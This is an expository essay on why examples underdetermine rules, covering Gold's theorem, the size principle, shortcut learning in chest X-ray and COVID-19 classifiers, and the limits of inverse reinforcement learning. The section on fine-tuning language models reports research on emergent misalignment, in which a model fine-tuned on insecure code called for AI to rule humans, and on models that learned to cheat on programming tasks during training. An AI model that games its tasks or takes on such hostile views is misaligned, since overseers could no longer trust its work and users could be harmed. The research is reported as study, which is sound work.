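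The second guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A simple detector could report "no errors" until it meets a statement labelled false that the model would produce, and then report "errors" from then on. Its reports would eventually be correct, but while it reported "no errors", nobody could tell whether the first error was still to come. The result is still a good reason to collect examples of wrong behaviour, such as readings that later turned out to be mistaken, instead of only adding more correct ones.

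### What a "normal" label rules out

A labelled X-ray archive contains more information than a stream of correct sentences. If each image has exactly one right label, labelling an image "normal" also shows that "pneumonia" is wrong for it. That eliminates every rule that would call the image pneumonia, but it doesn't help distinguish between rules that differ only on images outside the archive.

If labelled cases of every kind kept arriving, a learner could use what Gold called identification by enumeration. The learner numbers the candidate rules and always guesses the first one that fits the data so far. For each wrong rule listed before the true one, a case that contradicts it eventually arrives. But a hospital that doesn't treat young children will never receive the cases that would contradict a wrong rule about them. Until a contradiction arrives, the guess depends on the order of the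 list, which somebody chose before seeing any data.

Some labels eliminate fewer possible rules than they appear to. In CheXpert, a "no" based on a blank in a report doesn't mean the finding was absent. In driving, several actions are often acceptable, so a recording of someone stopping at an amber light doesn't show that driving on would have been wrong.

### The size principle

People often work out a rule from a few correct examples. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers, showed them one or more accepted numbers chosen at random, and asked them to rate how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 1 if it was a power of two and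 near 0 if it wasn't, even though the rule "even numbers" also fits those four examples.

Tenenbaum's explanation is that the examples would be a strange coincidence if the rule were "even numbers". Suppose somebody draws each example at random from the numbers a rule h accepts, and there are |h| of them. The probability of n particular examples is then

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h accepts them all, and zero otherwise. There are 6 powers of two between 2 and 64, and 50 even numbers up to 100. The four examples therefore favour "powers of two" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. This is the size principle: among rules that fit, smaller ones gain on larger ones with every new example. A single example favours "powers of two" by only about 8 to 1.

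Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, which compare how plausible the rules were beforehand, to give the final odds. A learner who initially thought "even numbers" was 100 times as likely would still favour "powers of two" by about 48 to 1.

Tenenbaum built a model on this principle with 5,083 candidate rules, and it explained 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored the size of the rules explained 74%. But the size principle alone would favour "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1, because the narrower rule accepts only the four numbers that people saw. Tenenbaum mentions this rule as a logical possibility that nobody would find plausible. The model avoids it because Tenenbaum didn't include it among the candidates. A learner therefore needs a prior preference to avoid rules that are too narrow, since the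 size principle only guards against rules that are too broad.

The calculation also depends on how the examples were chosen:

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Chance of 16, 8, 2, 64 if drawn from the rule | Chance if drawn from 1 to 100 regardless of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 100 million |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | 1 in 100 million |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6.25 million | 1 in 100 million |

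In the last column, somebody picks four numbers without knowing the rule, and the program happens to accept them all. The chance of picking those numbers is the same whichever rule is true, and all three rules are certain to accept them. The likelihood ratio between any two rules is therefore 1, and the examples only eliminate rules that don't fit. Researchers call drawing examples from those that fit the rule *strong sampling*, and drawing them regardless of the rule *weak sampling*. Fernbach (2006) found in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* that people follow the size principle more often when strong sampling is explicit, though not consistently.

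### How cases reach a hospital archive

Weak sampling is usually the more accurate assumption for a routine archive. A patient has a cough, a doctor orders an X-ray, and a radiologist labels it afterwards, so nobody selected the patient for the label. For a teaching collection, somebody went looking for cases of pneumonia. Those cases still aren't a random sample of all pneumonia cases, because people tend to choose typical examples, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Bayesian Concept Learning*. Many research datasets mix the two kinds of sampling, for instance by adding extra cancer cases to a routine archive because cancers are rare.

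A learner's assumption about how examples were chosen can change what it concludes. Suppose an archive has 20 X-rays labelled "pneumonia", all from adults, and a fifth of all pneumonia X-rays in the country come from children. If the 20 were drawn at random from the national total, the chance of getting no children would be only about 1%. A learner that assumed strong sampling would start to suspect that "pneumonia" doesn't apply to children. But if local children go to a separate hospital, the archive would contain only adults even if the label applied to children too. The learner can't tell from the images which explanation is right, but whoever assembled the archive can probably say.

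Engineers also choose between assuming weak and strong sampling, often without discussing it. The usual way to train a classifier corresponds to weak sampling, because it scores only how well the classifier predicts the label of each image it receives, so a rule gains nothing by covering fewer images. Training a language model to predict text is closer to strong sampling, because the model must divide a fixed amount of probability among all possible texts, and any it gives to texts that never appear is unavailable for those that do. This discourages nonsense, but it also discourages correct sentences that are rare.

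### Grue and quus

Two arguments from philosophy go further than Gold's theorem. The first is from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose a date in the future. Something is "grue" if people examine it before that date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for the first emerald dug up after that date.

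Negative examples don't help here, because anything examined so far that isn't green isn't grue either. The size principle needn't help, since there may be as many grue things as green ones. Goodman argued that which word seems needlessly complicated depends on the language one starts from. Our definition of "grue" mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and to them "green" would be the contrived word. Goodman thought we are entitled to prefer "green" because people have long used it in predictions.

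A rule that is simple for a radiologist may not be simple for a neural network classifier. Radiologists think in terms of lungs and fluid, but the markings of a particular scanner may be easier for a network to use, and this difference is one source of shortcuts.

The second argument is from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so to be consistent they should answer 5. All their past answers fit both rules, because those answers involved only numbers below 57.

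Goodman's problem is about what a learner can predict, while Kripke's sceptic asks whether there is any fact about which rule the person was following. Writing the rule down doesn't settle it, because the written words need interpreting too. Kripke argues that it doesn't help to know the person would have answered 125 if asked for 68 + 57, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what they would say isn't always what they mean. The radiologists who missed 20 tumours would probably miss them again, but they didn't mean "tumour" to exclude the faint ones.

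Kripke reads Wittgenstein as answering that a person counts as meaning addition if their answers agree with those of the people around them. Many philosophers reject this answer, and many deny that Wittgenstein held it. If this answer is right, and a new kind of scanner shows something no radiologist has seen before, there may be no existing fact about whether their word "pneumonia" covers it. The profession would have to decide, and the hospital's aim of finding treatable disease would give it a reason to decide one way or the other.

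In practice, learners get past these problems by favouring some rules before they see any data. As Johnson showed, a preference can't make a learner succeed on every candidate, so it helps only if the true rule is among those the learner favours. Tenenbaum's volunteers had learned much the same arithmetic as the experimenter, so the rule they found natural was the one the experimenter had in mind. The rules a neural network tends to learn depend on its design and training procedure, and there is no general reason for them to match the rules a radiologist would find natural.

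## What trained models learned instead of the intended task

A model trained on labelled X-rays learns one of the many rules that fit the labels, and researchers have tested what kind of rule it learned. A model with a good score can still go wrong in three ways. If the labels are wrong, it may learn the mistakes. If the labels are right, it may still learn a wrong rule that happens to produce them, for example by recognising the scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. Or it may learn the right rule but apply it badly, for example by missing a tumour because the image is blurred.

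The three failures need different remedies, since new labels won't help a model that recognises scanners. But all three can produce the same score, so a study has to be designed to tell them apart.

### Ten models with the same score

A setting called the seed fixes the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the numbers it starts from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models repeatedly on the same labelled data and changed only the seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data (cases set aside from the same source as the training data).

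One of their experiments used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The team took a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on eye images from the US and India. They did this ten times with different random seeds, then compared the ten models on 3,712 ordinary test images and on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

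The ten AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and by more than the smaller number of images would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). The team also checked how closely the probabilities predicted by two of the models matched the actual rate of disease. The two models' calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the fifth, so a hospital about to buy the fifth camera couldn't have used their ordinary test scores to choose between them.

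The effect was larger with everyday photographs. Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between scoring well on the data and doing the intended task. Their example of a conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model needs to use the ink to get the best possible score on such data, so every retrained copy should have the same fault. If copies behave differently, the data was underspecified, and chance determined what each copy learned.

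The ten eye models were trained on the same labels, so wrong labels can't explain why they differed. But the experiment doesn't show which features each model used. One may have relied on something peculiar to the familiar cameras, while another used the right signs but performed badly on images from an unfamiliar camera. The team also compared ten skin-condition classifiers across skin types, but that evidence is weaker. The variation looked systematic for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and the researchers call these results exploratory.

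### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A single label often covers several kinds of case, and a model can do badly on one of them without lowering its overall score much. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Their best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

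The researchers examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed had no chest drain, then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found that 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already getting treatment, so the model did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

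This comparison alone doesn't prove that the model was detecting drains, because patients with drains may have had larger collapses, which are easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Earlier work had found that models detect pneumothorax better in one sex than the other, and the two sexes also had drains at different rates. The difference in performance was significant when the researchers left the drains as they were (p < 0.001), but not when they balanced the data so that drains were equally common (p > 0.1). This is what we would expect if the models used drains, although a smaller difference could remain undetected. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still uses this problem to test remedies, with training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain.

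Some of the labels were also wrong. Kale and Bajwa (2026) point out in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* that some ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax" were taken after treatment, when the air had gone but the drain was still in place. Looking for a drain is about the only way to reproduce the label on those images, so training on them rewarded models for detecting drains rather than pneumothorax.

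Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found weak subgroups in two other datasets, and the likely causes are different:

| Task | Result on all cases | Weak subgroup | Result on subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax on chest X-rays | AUC 0.87 | No chest drain | AUC 0.77 |
| Any abnormality on bone and joint X-rays | AUC 0.91 | Degenerative joint disease | AUC 0.76 |
| Hip fracture on pelvic X-rays | Sensitivity 98.1% | Subtle fractures | Sensitivity 90.0% |

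For degenerative joint disease, the most likely cause is faulty labels. When a radiologist reviewed the images, only 60% of those with worn joints had been labelled "abnormal". Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter much, as Wood and colleagues found with head scans. Oakden-Rayner's thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), adds that networks tolerate random label errors fairly well, but that errors that depend on image content do more damage. Other examples make up for an occasional forgotten label, but if radiologists routinely skip worn joints, the model learns that worn joints are normal.

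The errors on subtle hip fractures look more like the right rule applied badly, since faint fractures are hard for anyone to see. But this reading is a guess, because there were only 38 of these fractures and the study didn't test what information the model used. Badgeley and colleagues showed in 2019 that another network predicted hip fractures partly from facts about the patient and the hospital's procedures.

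### COVID-19 classifiers and the letters on the film

The roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues uses COVID-19 classifiers as its example of shortcuts. In 2020 many groups published programs that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind to find out how they worked (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

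Many groups with published work had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. The team built its first dataset the same way, with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14. So any consistent difference between the sources, even in lettering, predicted the label. The team took all the images in a second dataset from one region of Spain, expecting this to leave fewer shortcuts.

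DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each of two datasets, then tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other. They report that the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on the other.

The drop is unlikely to have arisen because "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish patients may have had COVID-19 without any visible sign of it. But the drop persisted when the team relabelled the Spanish images to count only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

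The team first looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, or the edges of the image. The team then trained other networks to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones. These networks made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also changed the letters and the borders.

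In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. For the negative image, the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 went from about one in a million to about even. Only a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Since the patient's lungs hadn't changed, the test shows that the model used the marker, but not how much its overall score depended on markers.

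DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. This is a rough estimate, based on their reasoning that about half the performance disappeared on the other dataset and that some of the rest could also have come from shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at a new hospital as at the old one, and the patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. A shortcut that works in both places causes no drop in performance, so a good result at a second hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts.

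The team audited reconstructions of the published programs. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tended to publish directions for building a model instead of the model itself, and that training involved randomness, so the same directions could produce a range of models. The team built hundreds of models and found that changing the data had much more effect than changing the network's design. Their results are strong evidence against this way of collecting data, but they can't show what any particular published program had learned.

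### Answering radiology questions without the image

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. These models may also answer correctly without using the image, because the question alone can contain enough clues.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, collected 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without the image fell to 20%. GPT-5 therefore probably used the original combination of options to help it answer, perhaps because many such questions are public and were in its training data. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually refused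 to answer, which is what a hospital would want if an X-ray failed to upload.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of this. On yes-or-no questions, a model that normally scores 80% would keep more than 60% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

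In another experiment, which gives stronger evidence, they trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the commercial models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This could happen even if every answer in the benchmark were correct, because a rule about wording was enough to reproduce the answers.

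This shows that the benchmark is a poor test, but a model that can answer without the image may still use the image when given one. Models released since may also rely on images more. A better test keeps the question the same and changes the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to systems with publicly downloadable weights, including five vision-language models and two language models that received only the question. The researchers then replaced each X-ray with another patient's. If the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding in question, a model that had answered correctly should have changed its answer.

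LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one. The other three vision-language models used the image but still kept about half of their originally correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label.

A medical language model without access to the images scored 55.3% overall, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on a block of questions in which every finding was present, where always answering yes would score 100%. On questions that needed the image, the best vision-language model beat the language model by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On a separate balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and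 73%.

A model that correctly changes its answer when the X-ray is replaced may not have recognised the disease itself. Lotfinia and colleagues chose the replacement X-rays only by the finding in the question, so the images also differed in tubes, other illnesses and how the hospital took them. A model that detected pneumothorax by the chest drain used to treat it could pass this test.

The researchers also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. The three vision-language models that used the image changed only 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers. Keeping the same answer isn't proof of a shortcut, because signs of disease often extend beyond the marked area. When two radiologists took the same test on a smaller set, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%.

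### Models that never report a collapsed lung

Kale and Bajwa's study comes closest to isolating cases where a model has the right rule but applies it badly. They asked five open vision-language models about seven findings on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14. On 432 images labelled "pneumothorax", two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered no every time. MedGemma detected pneumothorax in 38% of them and Lingshu in 67%. The wrong answers were fluent. In one, Qwen2.5-VL correctly described the gap that a collapsed lung leaves beside the chest wall, then stated that there was no gap.

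The researchers repeated the test on a second collection in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The two models again detected 0 out of 432, including none of the 144 largest, so wrong labels weren't the cause. Kale and Bajwa also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and it could detect pneumothorax even though the models never reported it. They conclude that the networks represented the finding, if weakly, and suppressed it in the answer.

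However, a probe can use anything that correlates with the label, which could include drains. The result shows that the networks contained information related to pneumothorax, but not quite that they had recognised it.

MedGemma is a better example than these two models of the paper's point that a good average can hide this failure. The two models had poor averages, at 53.4% and 51.8% where guessing gives 50%. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, and detected 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, but it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays that didn't show it.

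HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned on medical data. One detected two thirds of the collapsed lungs, and the other detected none.

### Fine-tuning language models on examples of behaviour

Developers also fine-tune language models on examples of the behaviour they want, and the examples can leave just as much of that behaviour unspecified. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model called BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seeds. Every version's agreement with human ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90, but some versions associated occupations with men or women much more strongly than others did. The correlation between a version's associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

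In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow task had changed the model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

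Both "write insecure code" and "harm the person who is asking" fit all 6,000 examples. Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps to separate the two. They kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Fine-tuning on these examples didn't produce the broad change, so the insecure code alone can't have been enough to cause it.

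Adding a reason changed what the model learned from the same answers, which is important for anyone who states a requirement through examples. X-ray labels, for instance, come without reasons. The model may not have grasped the purpose of the class, though, because the rewritten examples also fit a simple rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for it", which doesn't imply hostility in other conversations.

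Researchers at Anthropic reported something similar later in 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other ways, but much less when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, so the instructions had mainly changed what else they learned from cheating.

Training on examples of good behaviour has side effects, as training on insecure code does. In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues published *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, which tests whether developers could foresee these effects. The researchers took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its models. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on examples of one value at a time, and measured how this affected the other values in 11,188 scenarios where two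 values conflict.

Each model received a score between 0 and 1 for how far it acted on a given value. If the score was a before fine-tuning on some other value and a′ afterwards, the effect G is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives G = 0.5, because the training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

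Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before any fine-tuning. They first used software to measure how similar the written descriptions of two values were, but this similarity had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. They did better by giving the model responses that supported or opposed each value and comparing its internal activity. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so developers who used this method would still fail to anticipate many effects. People might predict more from the descriptions than the software did, but the study didn't test this.

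The researchers compared each model with its own starting point, so they can attribute the changes to the training examples, but it is harder to attribute them to the value the examples were supposed to teach. For one of their two training methods, they searched existing collections for pairs of replies where one reply showed more of the value than the other. The more honest reply in a pair may also be the kinder one, so a model that becomes kinder after training on "honesty" may have learned exactly what its examples had in common, just as the pneumothorax model learned about drains.

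## Inferring a person's goal from their actions

A program that copies a radiologist's decisions also copies the radiologist's mistakes. An alternative is to work out what the radiologist was trying to achieve and build a system to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the first step by searching for a goal that would make a person's recorded behaviour sensible. One use listed in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) is measuring how doctors trade risk against benefit when they choose treatments. If the search worked, it would give the hospital a statement of the radiologist's intent, which its labelled images don't contain.

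### States, actions, rewards and policies

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal and looks for behaviour that achieves it. It describes the world as a set of *states*, such as "this patient has an undetected tumour". In each state someone chooses an *action*, such as scanning the patient or waiting, and each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a state or a move between states is. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

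Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1. The *value* of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does and carries over better to new situations.

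### Ng and Russell's procedure

The simplest of the three methods assumes that the expert always acts optimally and that we know how likely each action is to lead to each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) and Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explain the steps:

1. Let R be the unknown list of rewards, one for each state. Let P* be the table of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's actions, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a.
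2. Write down the value of every state if the expert carries on as before. This is (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Keep only the rewards for which no other action would do better in any state. For every action a, each entry of (P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R must be at least zero.
4. From the rewards that remain, choose the one that puts the expert's action furthest ahead of the next best action, with a limit on the size of any single reward. Subtract a penalty, λ times the total size of the rewards, to favour goals that involve only a few states.

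Step 4 is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently.

Suppose there are two states, "tumour undetected" and "tumour detected". Scanning always moves a patient from the first to the second, and waiting leaves the patient where they are. The radiologist always scans. Step 3 then reduces to

R(detected) ≥ R(undetected)

so the behaviour shows that detection is at least as good as non-detection, but not how much better. If the limit in step 4 is 10, the procedure returns 10 for "detected" and −10 for "undetected" when λ is below 1, and zero for both when λ is above 1. The direction of the preference came from the radiologist, while its size came from two settings that an engineer chose.

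Usually only a record of what the expert did in some cases is available, not the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell's third method handles this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as a car's average speed. It starts with a random policy and picks the weights under which the expert's recorded behaviour earns the most reward relative to that policy. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies being compared with the expert's behaviour, and repeats.

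A system can match an expert's performance without learning the expert's reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, any policy that produces the same expected total of each feature as the expert earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to build policies that perform nearly as well as the expert, but acknowledged that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. A hospital could therefore use such a method to get a system that performs about as well as its radiologists, but could not rely on it to learn what the radiologists are aiming at.

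### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

A reward of zero in every state passes step 3 whatever the expert does, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell use step 4 to avoid this.

Less trivial alternatives also fit. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that we can assign any number Φ(s) to each state and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, without changing which policies are optimal. The function Φ is called a potential. Over a long sequence of states the additions almost all cancel:

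[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Only the starting state's potential is left, and it is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. For example, let γ be 0.9 and give the state "biopsy booked" a potential of 10 and every other state zero. Booking a biopsy now adds 9 to the reward. Leaving that state one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 at the time of booking, so the two cancel. The new reward makes the radiologist appear to value booking biopsies more, but their behaviour is exactly the same as before.

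*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows when such ambiguity matters. It is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, if the expert acts optimally and the system will work in the same environment, any reward consistent with the expert's full policy can be used to find an optimal policy.

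Two rewards can explain the same behaviour in one environment but differ in another. Suppose 10% of the patients a radiologist recalls for further tests turn out to have cancer. A reward of 100 for each cancer found and nothing for a false alarm averages 10 per recall. So does a reward of 10 for every recall, whatever the tests show, and both explain the radiologist's decisions. If the system then moves to a population where only 1% of such patients have cancer, the first reward averages 1 per recall and the second still averages 10. The system would therefore value each recall ten times as much, on average, if it had inferred that the radiologist wants to recall people rather than to find cancer.

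Comparing groups with different cancer rates would separate these two rewards, but only if we assume that the payments are the same for every group. Skalse and colleagues proved that without some such assumption, the behaviour puts essentially no constraint on the reward wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends this to very small changes in the environment, and to changes in the discount factor alone. These are worst-case results, meaning that some reward that fits the data is as wrong as it could be, though an algorithm will not necessarily pick it.

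Recent work hasn't removed the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in a more general setting that behaviour determines the reward only up to potentials and any changes in cases that never arise, such as children at a hospital that treats only adults. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers increasingly look for the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour instead of choosing one. Narrowing that set takes outside information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which learns from several imperfect experts, picks the reward that best separates them from a policy known to be much worse, which for a hospital could be never recalling anybody.

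Economists have studied nearly the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. One of their solutions, which Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), is to fix the reward for one action in advance. This can determine the rewards for the other actions, but an analyst who fixes the reward for sending a patient home has assumed part of what the hospital wanted to find out.

### A recall threshold with two explanations

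The ambiguity is worse when the expert makes mistakes. Suppose a radiologist recalls every patient whose true risk of cancer exceeds 4%. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed cancer cost w. For a patient with risk p, sending them home costs pw on average and recalling them costs 1 − p. A reader who judges risk accurately therefore recalls the patient when

p > 1 / (1 + w)

A threshold of 4% gives w = 24, so this reader treats a missed cancer as being as bad as 24 false alarms.

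But the radiologist may overestimate risk. If a true risk of 4% looks like 10% to them, their threshold on the risk they perceive is 10%, and w is 9. Other explanations fit as well:

| Perceived risk when the true risk is 4% | False alarms that equal one missed cancer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 4% | 24 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

The reader in the last row minds a false alarm four times as much as a missed cancer, yet recalls the same patients as everyone else in the table. As long as patients at higher true risk also look riskier to the reader, the decisions are identical in every case, so a longer record doesn't help show how much the reader minds each kind of error.

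The difference matters once software estimates the risk accurately. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 6% risk, about 60 have cancer. With w = 24, missing those cancers by sending everyone home is as bad as 60 × 24 = 1,440 false alarms. Recalling everyone causes only about 940, so the software should recall them. With w = 9, missing the cancers is only as bad as 540 false alarms, so the software should send everyone home. If the hospital attributes the wrong goal to its radiologist, the software will either miss about 60 cancers the radiologist would have wanted to find or raise about 940 false alarms the radiologist would have wanted to avoid.

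### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this kind of example into a general argument:

1. What a person does depends on a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.
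2. For any reward at all, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. It could simply ignore the reward and do whatever the person does. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward.
3. We might respond by preferring the simplest combination of planner and reward, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. But every combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
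4. Some absurd combinations are hardly more complex than the behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit.
5. The combination we would consider correct also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. The behaviour doesn't contain that information, so the correct combination is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

A preference for simplicity therefore favours the wrong answer. For a radiologist, the absurd combinations in step 4 would look like this:

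| What the radiologist wants | How the radiologist plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives the recorded labels regardless |
| To give exactly the recorded labels | Picks the most rewarding label every time |
| To give any label except the recorded one | Picks the least rewarding label every time |

The X-ray classifier was originally required to reproduce the recorded labels. A search for the simplest goal behind those labels can produce the same requirement, a reward for matching them exactly. Under that goal, repeating a label that missed a tumour counts as a success.

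Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. If the records fit a radiologist who wants to find cancer and is fairly good at it, they fit equally well a radiologist who wants to miss cancer and is fairly bad at it. A system that knows nothing about the reward can't rule out a very bad result by acting cautiously, because every policy does at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward.

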